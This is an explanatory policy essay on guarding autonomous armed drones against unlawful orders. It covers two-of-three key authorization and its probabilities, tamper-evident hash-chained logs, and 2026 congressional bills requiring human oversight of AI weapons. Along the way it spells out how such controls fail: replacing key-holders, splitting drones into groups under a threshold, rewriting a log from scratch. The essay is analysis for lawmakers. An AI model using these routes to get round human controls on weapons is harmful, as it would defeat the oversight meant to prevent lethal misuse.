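| Rule | Unlawful orders stopped | Lawful orders blocked |
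|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 80% | 5% |
| Two of three must agree | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 99% | 14% |

The two-of-three rule does better than a single key-holder on both counts, but its advantage depends on who the key-holders are. If each is more likely to obey an unlawful order than to refuse it, the order is more likely to get through under the rule than with a single key-holder. For example, if each refuses only 20 percent of the time, the rule stops about 10 percent of unlawful orders, while a single key-holder would stop 20 percent.

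If one superior can dismiss all three key-holders, he can respond to their refusal by replacing two of them with loyalists who are each 90 percent likely to approve his order. The chance that both sign is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent, and if one refuses, he can appoint someone else. On average he needs only about 2.2 appointments to get two signatures, so the key-holders do little more than delay him, even though the cryptography still works perfectly.

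In October 1973, Nixon wanted the Justice Department to fire Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The Attorney General and his deputy refused and left office, and the third in line dismissed Cox the same evening. The public reaction then forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, so the refusals had some effect, but that effect would have come too late if the order had been for a drone strike on Cox.

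Congress could lengthen the delay by barring a new key-holder from signing for 72 hours. That would defeat an order to stop a vote the same day. The waiting period might also survive a court challenge more easily than a ban on dismissals, which *Trump v. Slaughter* makes doubtful, because the President could still remove any key-holder. His lawyers would still argue that it interferes with his command. Congress could not give a share of the key to one of its own officials, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress may not give executive power to an officer whom it can remove.

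Divided authorization would work best against a rogue commander, a thief with one share, or an engineer who wanted to change the drones' settings secretly. It would not stop a President whose key-holders agreed with him, or one who used drones that the key-holders had already activated for another purpose. If the rule applied only to forces of more than 50 drones, someone could avoid it by launching them in groups of 50 or fewer.

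The rule would require two signatures to activate a force or change its instructions, but not for each shot, and would exempt defense against incoming weapons. Without these limits, commanders could object that getting the signatures would take too long during a missile attack. The exemption would need narrow wording, because a President could describe almost any deployment around the Capitol as defensive.

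### Records that nobody can alter

Keeping records would leave the decision with the commander but make it harder to hide. Each time someone gave an order or changed a setting, the system would write an entry with the time and the person's identity. It would then compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the entry. Each new entry would include the hash of the previous one, so if someone deleted an old entry, the hash in the next entry would no longer match the entry before it.

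Someone who controlled the whole log could still rewrite it from the beginning and compute new hashes. To guard against this, the system could send the latest hash every hour to the Pentagon's inspector general and the congressional armed services committees. The recipients could not read the secret entries from a hash, but if they later inspected the log, they could tell whether anyone had changed the earlier entries since they received the hash.

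Such records would expose an officer who secretly lowered the drones' threshold for recognizing launchers. They could also settle factual disputes, such as whether the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was in automatic mode. They would be less useful for showing why someone gave an order, and they could miss an instruction a superior gave by telephone.

Logs deter only people who expect to face consequences. In a hypothetical example of Feaver's model, generals delay closing a base because they gain 10 by delaying and the expected punishment is only 8. With the same figures, a log that raises the chance of detection from 40 to 95 percent would raise an officer's expected punishment to 19, enough to deter him. But if a promised pardon cuts the chance of punishment after detection from 50 to 2 percent, the expected punishment is only 0.76, even with the log.

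A President who is immune from prosecution for official acts has less to fear from the log than the officer does. Someone who expects a coup to succeed has even less to fear, because he would control the prosecutors and probably the archive. Inspectors general are also vulnerable, as Trump showed in January 2025 when he dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

Permanent records could make officers hesitate in battle for fear that a committee will later second-guess them, but the same records would protect officers who acted properly on bad information. Congress could also make the log useful before an attack by requiring immediate notice to its committees whenever someone permits armed drones to operate near the Capitol. This would warn members, but they would still need someone able to stop the drones.

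### The bills of 2026

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. It would bar the Department of Defense from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would also bar the department from using autonomous weapons for lethal force "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". Slotkin's announcement, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use*, described the second provision as a ban on killing without human authorization. The bill's text is weaker, because a person can supervise an attack without authorizing each target.

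The bill would require other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to follow Directive 3000.09 as it stood on January 25, 2023. That would keep the senior officials' approvals in force even if the Department rewrote the directive. But the Secretary could personally waive these rules for a weapon for up to a year at a time. He would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver, and that the weapon departed from its commander's intent no more often than trained human operators did. The second condition concerns only how well the weapon follows its commander's intent, so a drone that closed the Capitol as ordered would meet it.

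Another clause may offer more protection in that case. It would bar the Department from using AI to target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", and the Secretary could not waive this ban. Excluding all members of Congress from a building would be hard to justify person by person. A President's lawyers might still claim that the drones were guarding a place, not targeting anyone. The bill was still in committee at the end of August, according to Modern Action.

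Other bills would place a responsible person in the process. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require designated decision-makers with documented authority and a practical ability to stop the system, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026). Senator Schiff's bill would require an accountable commander for any engagement involving an AI-enabled weapon, according to The Debrief's *We Must Act Now*. A bipartisan House bill would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal attacks, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Because of the "or," oversight alone might be enough. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that did not use AI. Missile defense would be exempt.

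Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate's version of the 2027 defense authorization bill would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a means of stopping them, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would also put the existing review process into law and create a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check the weapons, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) adds that the bill would ban using the technology to monitor or target individuals in the United States.

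The House version would leave more to the Pentagon. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that the House version would give the Department a year to update its policy, which would have to include procedures for identifying who authorizes, supervises and ends an attack. They add that the Senate version does not directly address the Deputy Secretary's power to waive the review.

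These clauses would stop a Secretary from removing the requirement for human judgment with a new directive. They would offer less protection against an unlawful order from a President, because one commander loyal to the President could serve as the responsible human. Requiring records also does not by itself prevent someone from altering them.

Opponents of detailed statutes can argue that Congress would be writing fixed rules for weapons that change every few months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest letting strict rules expire after one or two years, so that Congress must revisit them. That would keep the law current, but a President would also know the date on which the limits would end unless both chambers acted.

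The Senate bill stalled on July 14, when a motion to begin debate fell short on a vote of 50 to 46, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In early December the two chambers' compromise was expected within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, but it was not yet public whether the clauses on autonomous weapons had survived. Senator Jack Reed co-wrote the proposal on which the Senate clauses are largely based. If the bill expires with this Congress, he could reintroduce them in the next one, since he is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee then.
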